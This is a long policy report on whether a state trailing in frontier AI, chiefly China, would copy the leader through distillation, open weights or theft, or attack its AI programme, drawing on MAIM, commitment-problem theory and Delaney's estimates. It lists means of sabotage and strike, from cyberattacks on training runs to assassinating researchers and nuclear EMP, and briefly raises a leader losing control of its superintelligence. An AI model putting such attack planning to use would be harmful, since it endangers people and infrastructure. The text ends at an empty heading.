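# Fast followers in the AI race: would a rival copy the leader or attack it?

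## The choice facing a state that is behind in AI

The United States and China are competing to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. International security researchers worry that the competition could end in violence, and they disagree largely about what the state in second place would do. In this report, the leader is the state whose developers have the most capable AI, and a follower is a state that trails it. Some analysts expect the follower to act as a fast follower, a business term for a firm that lets a competitor pioneer a technology and then copies or adapts it quickly, at lower cost and risk. Others expect it to attack the leader's AI programme before the gap grows too wide.

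Suppose a government's intelligence service reports that a rival's best AI models are eight months ahead, up from five months a year ago. The rival's AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI, so the gap will probably keep widening. The rival has threatened nobody, and its AI companies mostly sell software to other businesses. What can the government do?

### The options, from least to most hostile

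| Option | What the follower does | Effect on the leader's programme |
|---|---|---|
| Bargain for limits | Offers to restrain its own AI if the leader does the same | Slows or stops by agreement |
| Build independently | Trains its own models with its own chips and ideas | None |
| Copy open work | Adapts papers, code and models that others have published | None |
| Copy without permission | Trains its models on the outputs of the leader's models | Continues, but loses some commercial value |
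| Steal | Takes models or trade secrets by hacking or through insiders | Continues, but loses its exclusivity |
| Sabotage covertly | Corrupts software, cuts power or damages equipment, and denies it | Slows, perhaps for no visible reason |
| Strike openly | Destroys data centres or chip factories by force | Stops or suffers heavy damage, with a risk of war |

Bargaining harms nobody, but it needs a leader with some reason to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the problem as a game between a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which can race or pause, and shows how the outcome depends on the capability gap and the risk of catastrophe. In some cases both states would rather pause together than race together, but each fears pausing alone while the other continues to a risky victory. In others, both fear the rival's first-mover advantage more than catastrophe, and a race is the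 only stable outcome. A bargain may become possible later, under threat of attack. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important domain), Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

A follower may not have enough chips to build independently. The Chinese developer Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects that gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing access, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A state too small to race can still ally with a superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the "Vassal's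 Wager". The smaller state would give up its autonomy, because it would have no recourse against anything its patron did afterwards.

Open work is cheaper to copy. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and build on it. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A third country can therefore stay fairly near the frontier without training anything large itself. China gains less this way because its own firms have released dozens of open models, as the German broadcaster DW reported in 2026. Those firms lack the work that American companies keep closed.

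A follower can copy some of the leader's abilities through distillation, which means putting a great many questions to the leader's model and training its own model on the answers. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents and found increasingly sophisticated versions of the practice, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A follower can go further and steal the model's weights. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a huge lead is unlikely if nobody can stop well-resourced thieves, provided that the thief has the skill to use and improve what it takes. Delaney cautions that a follower short of chips may fail to compete even with the same models.

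Karl Mueller, in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, lists the possible targets of sabotage and open strikes: laboratories, chip foundries, data centres, power supplies, the models, and people, from researchers to investors. Delaney ranks the means of attack from mildest to most severe: cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, unattributed sabotage (such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables), repeated assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes, and nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the continental United States. Delaney thinks China is much less likely to use the severe means than the mild ones.

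For a state considering an attack on the leader's AI program, the chance of being identified matters about as much as the damage it could do. A missile strike is easy to trace, but the victim of a corrupted training run may not know who was responsible, which makes it hard to threaten retaliation. US policy also leaves it uncertain how the country would respond. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, identifies this as a significant gap in US strategy and recommends credible commitments to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure.

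### Prevention, pre-emption and espionage

An attack on a rival's AI programme would normally be preventive. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack aims to strike first when the attacker believes it is about to be attacked. Bombing an airfield where enemy bombers are refuelling is pre-emptive, but bombing a half-built data centre is preventive. Mueller deliberately defines preventive attack loosely, to include cyberattacks as well as armed force and exclude only the tools of normal peaceful competition. Writers on AI do not always distinguish the two terms. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses "Preemption" to name the region in which both states race, even though neither has to attack the other.

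Following can be an alternative to preventive attack, but not to pre-emptive attack, because it takes time. A government that fears what its rival will be able to do in three years can spend the first year spying, copying and building, and then reassess. A government that expects missiles tonight can't wait. The difference can shrink, though, when a longer-term danger gets so close that waiting another year no longer looks like an option. Miles Brundage, in the same volume as Mueller, warns that a state may feel an overwhelming need to strike first if it believes its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

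Espionage and sabotage can start from the same intrusion, since someone with access to a training cluster might copy the weights or plant malicious code in them. But stolen weights lose their value within months, so a spy needs the rival's programme to keep producing new ones, which sabotage aims to prevent. Sabotage also tends to reveal the intruder, and the victim then cuts off access. For these reasons, Mueller suggests that a fast follower would find preventive attack counterproductive and make espionage a priority. Spying can still help a state that is considering an attack, because a state that can see inside the leader's laboratories has a better chance of noticing when the lead becomes dangerous.

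### The fear that makes attack thinkable

The argument for attacking the leader depends on the fear that it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority so great that a state can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Without that fear, being eight months behind in a commercial technology would not ordinarily be a reason to risk war with a nuclear power. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it similarly, as a state's ability to get what it wants through every form of power, military or otherwise, and to keep doing so indefinitely.

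Both halves of the definition are demanding. A state that could win any conventional war but still had to fear nuclear retaliation would not qualify. The American nuclear monopoly did not qualify either, since it lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Delaney separates this kind of advantage from a stronger one, in which the state could also get its way with negligible losses. The difference matters to a follower because a leader that would surely win might still leave a rival alone if victory meant losing trade or a few cities.

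The usual explanation of how a lead of months could turn into something like this is automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI with little human help. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning of those who expect this. They argue that once the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI, the gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, and at an increasing rate. The leader would then turn its AI to weapons research, missile defence and cyberattacks that might disable a rival's ability to retaliate. The paper also describes a "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over much of the work that people do now but gives no state the means to prevail over all others. Patell and Guest also doubt that the leader could prevail, because it would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous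 level, which requires several difficult technical conditions to hold at once.

On either view, reaching superintelligence first does not settle the race. Delaney stresses that getting there a week early would not by itself give a state supremacy, because supremacy depends on the size of the lead. A state that stays close behind the leader therefore has little to fear from coming second.

Unless the leader can gain a decisive advantage, a state that falls behind in AI loses some export markets and some military edge, and can hope to recover both. A decisive advantage might permanently end the follower's independence. Patell and Guest call that outcome "trampling" and think that adversaries could come to see the risk of nuclear war as worth taking to avoid it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China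 or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". But they think either might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative were a rival with a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were evidently already improving itself very quickly.

### Who leads and who follows

As of late 2026, the United States leads in AI and China is the nearest follower. By Epoch AI's measure, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, with Chinese models some months behind. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a bipolar world in *The AI Balance of Power*, with the European Union and the Gulf states among the middle powers. Most of the literature therefore treats China as the state that must choose between copying the leader and attacking it, though the same reasoning would apply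 to the United States if it were behind. It may apply even more strongly to Russia, which, as Delaney notes, cannot otherwise compete in AI and so gives up less by attacking.

Private firms build the American models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies against a changing group of dozens in China. The US government buys from such firms, and Patell and Guest cite military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million. But the government does not run them, and Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control and use what a private laboratory had made. Chinese leaders might also see no separation between the firms and the state. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military analysts writing about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing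 system, consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Firms matter on the follower's side too. A Chinese company has commercial reasons to distil an American model and needs no order from Beijing to do it, whereas a missile strike does require a government order. Some copying will therefore go on without any government decision, and the government's choice is whether to attack as well.

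### Following and attacking together

A state that is behind could both copy the leader and attack it. It might copy the leader's models while secretly slowing the leader's data centres, or use sabotage to gain the time it needs to copy. It might also copy for as long as the gap stays small and attack only if the gap begins to widen rapidly. An attack could come in stages. Delaney expects that China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse.

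A follower that attacks the leader may find it harder to keep copying it. Sabotage puts the follower's spies at risk, and a leader that discovers it may cut off the chips and model access the follower depends on. Delaney also thinks that if China attacked American AI while expanding its own, it would probably provoke the United States to escalate. A follower that plans to attack eventually therefore has reason to wait until it has little left to gain by copying.

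Some strategists think that the threat of sabotage would by itself deter any bid for dominance, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Whether a follower would carry out such a threat, or prefer to go on copying, turns on four questions:

- Can the follower keep up? If copying, theft and its own research hold the gap to a few months, it has little reason to take the risks of an attack.
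- Could a lead become decisive before the follower closes it? A lead that brings only wealth and better weapons leaves the follower time to recover. If it brings lasting dominance, there may be no later chance to act.
- Would an attack succeed? A strike that delays the leader by a few weeks and starts a war is worse for the follower than doing nothing, however frightened it is.
- What do the lagging states believe? Their leaders will act on their own answers to the other three questions, and those answers may be wrong. Mueller argues that for deterrence the actual rate of progress towards advanced AI matters less than what decision-makers believe and expect about it. A government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will not go to war over it, even if the danger is real, and one that is convinced of the danger might attack a programme that was never going to produce it.

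## The case that a rival would follow

In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation works out how the United States could deter a Chinese attack on its AI programme, but concedes at the start that there may be nothing to deter. China's leaders might be "content to see the Americans win the race to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that does a broad range of important tasks better than people do) because they expect China to put it to better use. For the same reason, a fast follower would rather spy than attack. Mueller gives this possibility only a few sentences and does not say how likely it is. But he also assumes that AGI will take more than a few years to spread through economies, armed forces and governments. If so, a follower could reach AGI second and still have years to recover before it suffered for being late.

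Other writers have supplied the reasoning behind such a strategy. Put together, it runs like this:

1. The leader pays for the experiments that fail.
2. When an experiment succeeds, everyone learns that the thing is possible.
3. Copying it then costs less than discovering it did.
4. An attack on the leader would destroy the source of whatever the follower hoped to copy next.
5. National power comes from using a technology widely, more than from inventing it.

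If the claim about wide use is true, a state could follow and expect to win, rather than follow merely because it is too weak to do better.

### Letting the leader take the risks

A laboratory that tries an untested method may use up months of computing and end with nothing. Its rivals seldom hear about the failures, but they can see what it releases and put all their effort into copying it. In *The State of Chinese AI*, a deliberately extreme sketch from November 2024, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes Chinese developers chasing one Western product after another, from GPT-4's coding skills to the video generator Sora, because somebody else had already taken the risk.

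A rival can learn from a leader's success even when the leader keeps its method secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before it answered and did much better at mathematics and programming, but the company did not publish the training method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US congressional commission, calls R1 efficient and near-frontier. DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's release that a working method existed, although it still had to find one itself.

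Copying usually saves money, though perhaps less than one would guess. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, studied 48 new products in industries such as chemicals, drugs and electronics. On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long, but in roughly one case in seven they saved no money. AI could differ from these figures in either direction. A thief can duplicate a model's weights exactly, which nobody can do with a chemical plant. But a follower that trains its own version still has to pay for the chips and electricity of the final training run, however much it saved before then.

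Gwern also thinks that American racing gives rivals a motive to follow, and asks in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. Other countries would then know that AGI was possible, could borrow or steal much of the method, and would feel that they had to have it before it was too late. The United States could sabotage Chinese laboratories, seek UN approval for air strikes, license the technology to Beijing, or simply enjoy faster growth until rival AGIs arrived. Gwern expects governments to put off the drastic options and settle for an easier stopgap.

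If Gwern is right, a follower can safely let the leader win, because the leader won't do anything decisive with the victory. A cautious government in Beijing might not want to rely on that, since two of the four options amount to an attack on China. The follower's calm also looks temporary in Gwern's scenario, where Xi Jinping sees American AGI, realises the mistake and declares a national emergency. China then starts a crash programme, however, rather than launching a strike.

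Gwern based this picture of China on the physicist Steve Hsu's reports of conversations with Chinese investors and technologists. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) reposts Gwern's summary, and Hsu's corrections appear in the discussion below it. According to the summary, Chinese science rewards safe, easily cited work and discourages bold research, but does world-class follow-up once the government sets a clear target. China could therefore let the Americans pursue AGI, then take the results and sell them more cheaply, as the Chinese carmaker BYD did after Tesla.

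Hsu answered that Chinese institutions do go after obvious big wins, including AI, and that government and industry plan together to stay at the frontier. The "quiet confidence" Hsu had met in China was a belief that the country would not fall far behind, whereas Gwern had taken it for something closer to apathy. Either attitude would keep China from attacking, but confidence would be less durable than apathy, because a government that is sure of keeping up could have a reason to fight if it stopped being sure.

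### What an attack would destroy

Copying of every kind, like espionage, depends on the leader's programme continuing. Suppose a follower is six months behind and has no ideas of its own. If it wrecks the leader's data centres, it will run out of things to copy about six months later, and both programmes will stall. If it had left the leader alone, it would have kept getting a new generation of models every few months while the leader paid to develop them.

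Few followers are that helpless, and the argument weakens as a follower's own research improves. A state that could carry on alone might overtake the leader during the standstill. Attack would therefore be somewhat less self-defeating if China plans to stay at the frontier, as Hsu describes, than if it waits for American results, as Gwern describes.

The argument also assumes that the leader will always have a next model worth copying. If a government came to believe that the leader's next system would decide the race permanently, it would not hold off an attack in order to copy later models.

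### Use rather than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country can gain more from a technology than the country that invented it. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which almost every part of an economy can use. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, about a 2024 book on technology and the rise of great powers, Ding reasons that one nation can hardly keep all the innovations in such a technology to itself, and that countries differ much more in how thoroughly they adopt it. Adoption raises productivity, and productivity over decades decides which economy is the largest and most advanced. Ding found that in each of the past three industrial revolutions, the country that spread the new technology through its whole economy became the leading economic power. These countries had trained large numbers of ordinary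 engineers rather than relying only on a few exceptional inventors.

Ding uses Japan as a cautionary example. In the late twentieth century, many American commentators expected Japan to take over economic leadership because it was ahead in semiconductors and consumer electronics. Japanese productivity kept pace with American productivity in the industries that produced information technology but fell far behind in those that used it intensively, and Japan's overall productivity growth stalled in the 1990s.

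James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, expects something similar of military power. Engineering, production and training all take time, so there will almost always be a delay between an idea that AGI produces and a weapon that soldiers can use. He suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever state uses AGI to make its defence industry radically more efficient. That would require settling political and organisational disputes over who gains and who loses, which he thinks depends more on a country's government and society than on its AI.

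The same delay appears in civilian life. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but society to change only as fast as people and organisations do. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They do not treat such bottlenecks as permanent, and want researchers to ask how drug testing could become faster. They focus on how societies adapt and say little about great-power rivalry, but a follower could conclude that removing its bottlenecks sooner could make up for getting the technology later.

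A follower could overtake the leader by adopting AI faster. Suppose the leader reaches a certain level of AI a year before the follower, but needs five years to build it into its factories and armed forces. If the follower needs only three and a half years, it finishes six months ahead of the leader. The follower finishes first whenever it saves more time in adoption than it lost by coming second. The longer adoption takes everywhere, the more time the follower can save. If AI became good enough to cut adoption to a few months, a year's lead would be very hard to make up.

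### The plan that Alexander describes

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that China is already working along these lines. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which Alexander wrote in 2025, divides the race into computing power, models and applications. At the time, Alexander credited the United States with about ten times as much computing power as China, worth a lead of one to two years in models. The Chinese plan had three parts:

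- Catch up with American chip production, which Chinese planners expect to take about ten years.
- Accept weaker models in the meantime, but smuggle enough chips and steal enough technology to stay one or two years behind instead of four or five.
- Put AI to work faster than the Americans do, in robots, drones, factories and weapons.

In Alexander's illustration, the United States has GPT-7 and China has only the equivalent of GPT-6. But the American model sits in a data centre answering questions, while the Chinese one helps run schools, improve factories and fly drones.

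Alexander says that this account comes mostly from personal conversations, so it is a well-informed reconstruction rather than a Chinese government document. Others describe China's priorities similarly. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds Chinese policymakers more interested in efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines than in AGI. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, adds that China is promoting cheap, open-weight systems abroad because it recognises that having the most powerful model may not make a country the dominant AI power. China's models are currently some months behind, which is already better than the plan required.

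Ding and Alexander disagree about whether China is better at applications. Alexander points to China's record in solar power and high-speed rail as evidence that it can deploy things faster than the United States. Ding agrees that central direction works for high-speed rail, but thinks it works much less well for a general-purpose technology like AI, because thousands of small and medium-sized businesses have to find their own uses for it, and market forces push them to do that better than a ministry can. The Soviet Union pioneered new technologies but lacked the decentralised markets that would have spread them. According to Lawfare's introduction to an interview with Ding, a 2023 paper by Ding found China much weaker at diffusion than most people suppose.

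The scholar who best explains why a follower could win doubts that China will. That does not make China more likely to attack, because a government that overrates its ability to use AI will be even more content to let others invent it. It may change its mind if the gains fail to appear.

Alexander acknowledges that lagging by a year or two makes sense if AI remains a tool that somebody has to install, but not if American models could become superintelligent while Chinese ones were still approaching that level, because a lead in drones and humanoid robots would then count for little. Alexander infers that Chinese leaders do not really believe in superintelligence, and names Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as a notable exception. The calm that Alexander describes could therefore end if evidence changed the leaders' minds.

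### Firms that went first

Business researchers have argued for decades over whether entering a market first is an advantage. Early studies found that the firms that opened a market usually kept the largest share of it. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, objected that those studies had mostly counted survivors. They used reports written at the time to reconstruct the history of 50 product categories. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and the average pioneer held about 10% of its market. The firms that led once a market began to grow had entered it an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

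Teece (1986), in *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, explains how latecomers can win. An invention seldom makes money by itself, because somebody has to manufacture, sell and service it. The British company EMI introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s but had little experience of selling and maintaining complex medical equipment. Competitors such as General Electric had plenty, and EMI left the business within a decade. The plan Alexander describes depends on China's factories, much as General Electric relied on its sales and service network.

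Suarez and Lanzolla (2005), in *The Half-Truth of First-Mover Advantage*, argue that pioneers keep their lead most easily where the technology and the market both change slowly, and least easily where both change fast. Both change fast in AI, which favours the follower.

These findings are encouraging for a state that is behind, but they come from contests in which losing was bearable. No maker of CT scanners could use its scanners to put General Electric out of business permanently, and a firm that misjudges one market can try another. A state that followed and lost to a leader with a decisive advantage might not get a second attempt. Business history provides fair evidence that followers often catch up, but there is almost no evidence in it about what they would do if they feared they couldn't.

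### When the leader locks in its gains

Some pioneers do stay ahead. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) describes three ways they can do so: keeping a technological lead through experience or patents, taking control of scarce assets, and making it hard for customers to switch. In AI the obvious scarce asset is computing power. American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and Alexander found no Chinese equivalent.

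Catching up may also get harder as models grow. Gwern noted that one or two keen research groups could match a model trained on 128 chips without great effort. Matching one trained on a million chips, with several nuclear power plants to run them, would take a company or government willing to spend that much, and Gwern did not see the will for it at Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent. On this view, China would reach every American milestone eventually, but by then the frontier would have moved on each time. Gwern did not hold the view very firmly, and readers later argued over whether DeepSeek's success had refuted it. One participant in *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* thought it unclear that it had.

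A military lead can bring gains that outlast it. Fearon notes that early and skilful use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and expects that the first states to exploit AGI on the battlefield may be able to seize disputed territory or stop others from seizing it. A follower that caught up two years later would not get the land back just by having equally good software. But Fearon regards such gains as nothing new in military history, and thinks they would be limited to territory that a nuclear-armed opponent does not consider vital. A follower could lose something it cared about and still survive as a great power, so fear of lock-in gives it more reason to hurry than to risk nuclear war.

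### When the leader cuts the follower off

The follower's other weakness is that it depends on its rival for chips. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. With no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the ratio would fall to about 10, and if Washington allowed the chip sales under discussion at the time, to about 2. American policy could strongly affect whether China stayed close enough to follow. Alexander does not expect China to compete seriously on computing power until about 2035, and a strict enough embargo before then could make the strategy fail.

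Many people in China told Hsu that American chip controls had only helped Chinese companies, by forcing them to build a supply chain together. Alexander doubts that the controls changed much, because China has always wanted to make its own chips and would have tried anyway. Both views could be right over different periods, since an embargo may seriously harm a follower for ten years and leave it stronger afterwards. If the race is over in five years, that strength would come too late to help.

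Chips are also easier to withhold than ideas. Under almost any embargo, the follower will still learn from published research, from employees who change jobs and from the fact that a method works. Ding thinks Washington worries too much about such leaks and would do better to spread AI through its own economy.

A leader that managed to cut off everything would protect its lead but also give the follower one less reason to leave it alone, since a state with nothing left to copy loses less by attacking. Alexander reports a milder version of this argument, that the United States should sell China some chips so that China does not panic and work even harder to catch up. Alexander rejects it as too clever, because it would mean keeping the lead small now to have a bigger one later.

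## The case that a rival would attack

A state that follows has to live with whatever the leader does while it is ahead. The leader may sincerely promise to use its advantage gently, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it became strong enough to ignore everyone else. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The best argument for expecting an attack starts from this problem, and it holds even if neither side hates the other or miscalculates.

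### Why a declining state may fight now

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree about who would win could both gain by settling on roughly the terms a war would produce, without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked what stops them. Sometimes each side has secrets about its strength or resolve, and a reason to bluff about them. But he showed that two states can also fight when neither has any secrets, if power is shifting between them.

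Suppose two states share a prize worth 100 a year. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of taking all of it, but the war would permanently destroy a fifth of its value. From next year, one of them will have a 90% chance of winning a war.

1. If the declining state fights today, it can expect half of 80, or 40 a year.
2. If it waits, the rising state will be able to expect 72 a year from a war (90% of 80) and will accept nothing less. That leaves the declining state with 28 a year at most.
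3. The rising state could offer the whole prize this year to make up for it. The declining state would then gain 60 this year compared with fighting, but lose 12 in every later year. After five of those years the gain would be gone.
4. Both would do better if the rising state promised its rival 45 a year for ever. But next year the rising state could get more by threatening war, and nobody could make it keep its word.
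5. The declining state can see this coming, so it attacks today.

The example's numbers are invented, but *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives the general condition. For a state that cares mainly about the long run, fighting is the better choice when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that war destroys. The example meets this condition because 0.4 × 0.8 is 0.32, which is more than 0.2. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, any shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If war destroys half of it, no shift is large enough. By this condition, a follower would hardly ever choose nuclear war, but it might choose sabotage that destroys little of the prize after a fairly small shift in power. Unlike the war in the model, however, sabotage does not end the contest permanently.

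Powell finds that fighting results from shifts in power that are both large and rapid, because the rising state can compensate its rival only with what it has to give now. A lead in AI might therefore provoke an attack if it were gained in one year, but might never do so if it grew a little every year.

Fearon stresses that a declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In one of Fearon's examples, Germany's leaders before the First World War watched Russian power grow and expected Russia to push harder in the Balkans, at the expense of their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. Fearon thinks this logic made them much more willing to risk war, but did not cause the war by itself.

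A rising state can avoid an attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they gained territory and let their neighbours gain some too. An AI leader that let its rival copy its models would be doing something similar.

### From shifting power to MAIM

A country that breaks a treaty usually loses trade and allies. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that a state with a decisive strategic advantage would not have to care about those losses, and thinks that a country which developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain such an advantage. Its rivals might gladly accept that if it could guarantee to share the wealth and leave them alone, since the alternative is risking nuclear war. One way to offer a guarantee would be to build the AI so that it refused to help overthrow foreign governments and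 blocked any successor without the same rule, but Delaney doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit.

The best-known version of the argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who are respectively an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of a data company. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would leave rivals' nuclear deterrents intact, from a "strategic monopoly", their name for something close to a decisive strategic advantage. They think automated AI research could lead to such a monopoly. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if research as a whole went only ten times faster than today, a decade of progress would take a year.

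The follower is then at the leader's mercy if the leader keeps control of its superintelligence, and at the AI's mercy, along with everyone else, if the leader loses control. Copying could help with the first danger but not the second, because a state that trails by only a week could still suffer from its rival's accident.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that great powers "will not sit by quietly" while a rival races towards a monopoly. They also think that large AI projects are easy to sabotage. If every government knows both things, each will expect rivals to wreck any bid for dominance, and none will make one. This is the reasoning behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which they think already describes the superpowers' situation and requires no treaty. They think states could make it safer by agreeing on which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres far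 from cities, letting inspectors distinguish ordinary AI services from dangerous projects, and not burying data centres where no missile could reach them.

MAIM combines a forecast that a follower would attack with a hope that it will never need to. The hope depends on the forecast, because the threat of an attack won't deter the leader if the follower wouldn't carry it out.

The leader may also struggle to deter a follower by threatening to retaliate in kind. Mueller observes in Kreps and colleagues that a state losing the race might happily trade its rook for its opponent's queen. If the leader answered an attack on its data centres by destroying the follower's, the follower would lose the weaker of the two programmes. The leader would have to threaten something worse, which it might be reluctant to do over an attack that killed no one.

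### The dilemma over espionage

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gave a similar warning a few months before MAIM had a name. It starts from two assumptions made by American advocates of a race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might risk war to stop it. They might choose a limited attack with cyberweapons or conventional missiles over surrender or full nuclear war, judging that it would stay limited.

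Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such a war:

- Its rivals have not realised what superintelligence would mean. But then they are not racing, and the United States has no need to.
- It hides the project. They doubt that anyone could hide the buildings, the electricity use and the supply chains.
- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning the race itself. That requires a dangerously close contest, with no time to spare for safety.

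They also link following the leader to attacking it. If spies can get into the American project, rivals may keep pace with it, and the lead that justified the race disappears. If spies cannot get in, rivals may turn to force. Strict security could make force more tempting, since gathering the project's people and machines in one place makes them easier to destroy in a single attack.

Katzke and Futerman think each state would prefer not to build superintelligence if it could be sure the other was not building it either. They therefore do not conclude that war is likely whatever anyone does, and they recommend an agreement with inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that such an agreement could work without the threat of force.

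### Delaney's three premises

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the MAIM argument as three premises and estimates the probability of each.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate | Chance that it and the earlier premises all hold |
|---|---|---|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| Given that, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
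| Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

Disempowerment here means that the Communist Party falls or that China stops being a great power. On the second premise, Delaney thinks the strategic case for an attack is strong, but that starting one would be psychologically and institutionally hard. The reasons for doubt include fear of escalation, the lack of an obvious moment to act, and the possibility that China is confident it can follow fast enough to prevent a decisive American lead. On the third, Delaney thinks American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, though hawks might see backing down as weakness.

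The figure of about 25% is the chance that the whole argument holds. The 42% figure is more relevant to the narrower question of whether the follower would attack, because the third premise is about the American response. Neither figure is the probability of war, because a cyberattack that ruined enough training runs would satisfy the second premise without armed force.

The six-month threshold also excludes sabotage that delayed American laboratories by only five months, and serious attempts that failed. The premises also leave out an attack on data centres during a war over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. If the other estimates are right, the chance that China attempts some sabotage must therefore be higher than 42%. But a six-month delay is far short of the original conclusion that the United States would never develop superintelligence alone.

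Delaney multiplies the estimates on the assumption that the premises are largely independent, but because each estimate is conditional on the earlier premises, the multiplication would be correct even without that assumption. A harder problem is that the earlier premises depend on what each side expects to happen later. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back, and the United States might not race at all if it expected an attack and expected to give in. The threat would then have worked, yet the second premise would be false because no attack took place. The estimates are also one researcher's judgements, and the result depends heavily on them. If each premise were given 80%, the product would be 51%, and at 50% it would be about 13%.

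### The objections from RAND

Three RAND researchers published a critique in the same month as *Superintelligence Strategy*. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that threats of sabotage could keep the peace. According to Mazarr, who later restated their main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. Nor would either know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, especially as there is no clear threshold for striking. Two governments watching each other for signs of a breakthrough could end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

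The critics also argued that the threat might fail to deter. A state would lose its AI programme whether it gave the programme up out of fear or a rival destroyed it, so it might as well continue and hope that no attack comes.

Some of these objections suggest that a rival would follow the leader instead of attacking, since a government that lacks the means, the information and a clear signal has good reasons to hold back. But the warning about a hair trigger makes sense only if governments might attack, perhaps by mistake, so MAIM can be a bad policy even if its forecast of attack is right.

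Mazarr also questions the forecast. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with years between a discovery and its practical use. If he is right, power will shift too slowly to meet Powell's condition, and no single moment will force a follower to choose between war and submission. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI and make their societies and AI industries harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience to discourage attack.

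### The reply

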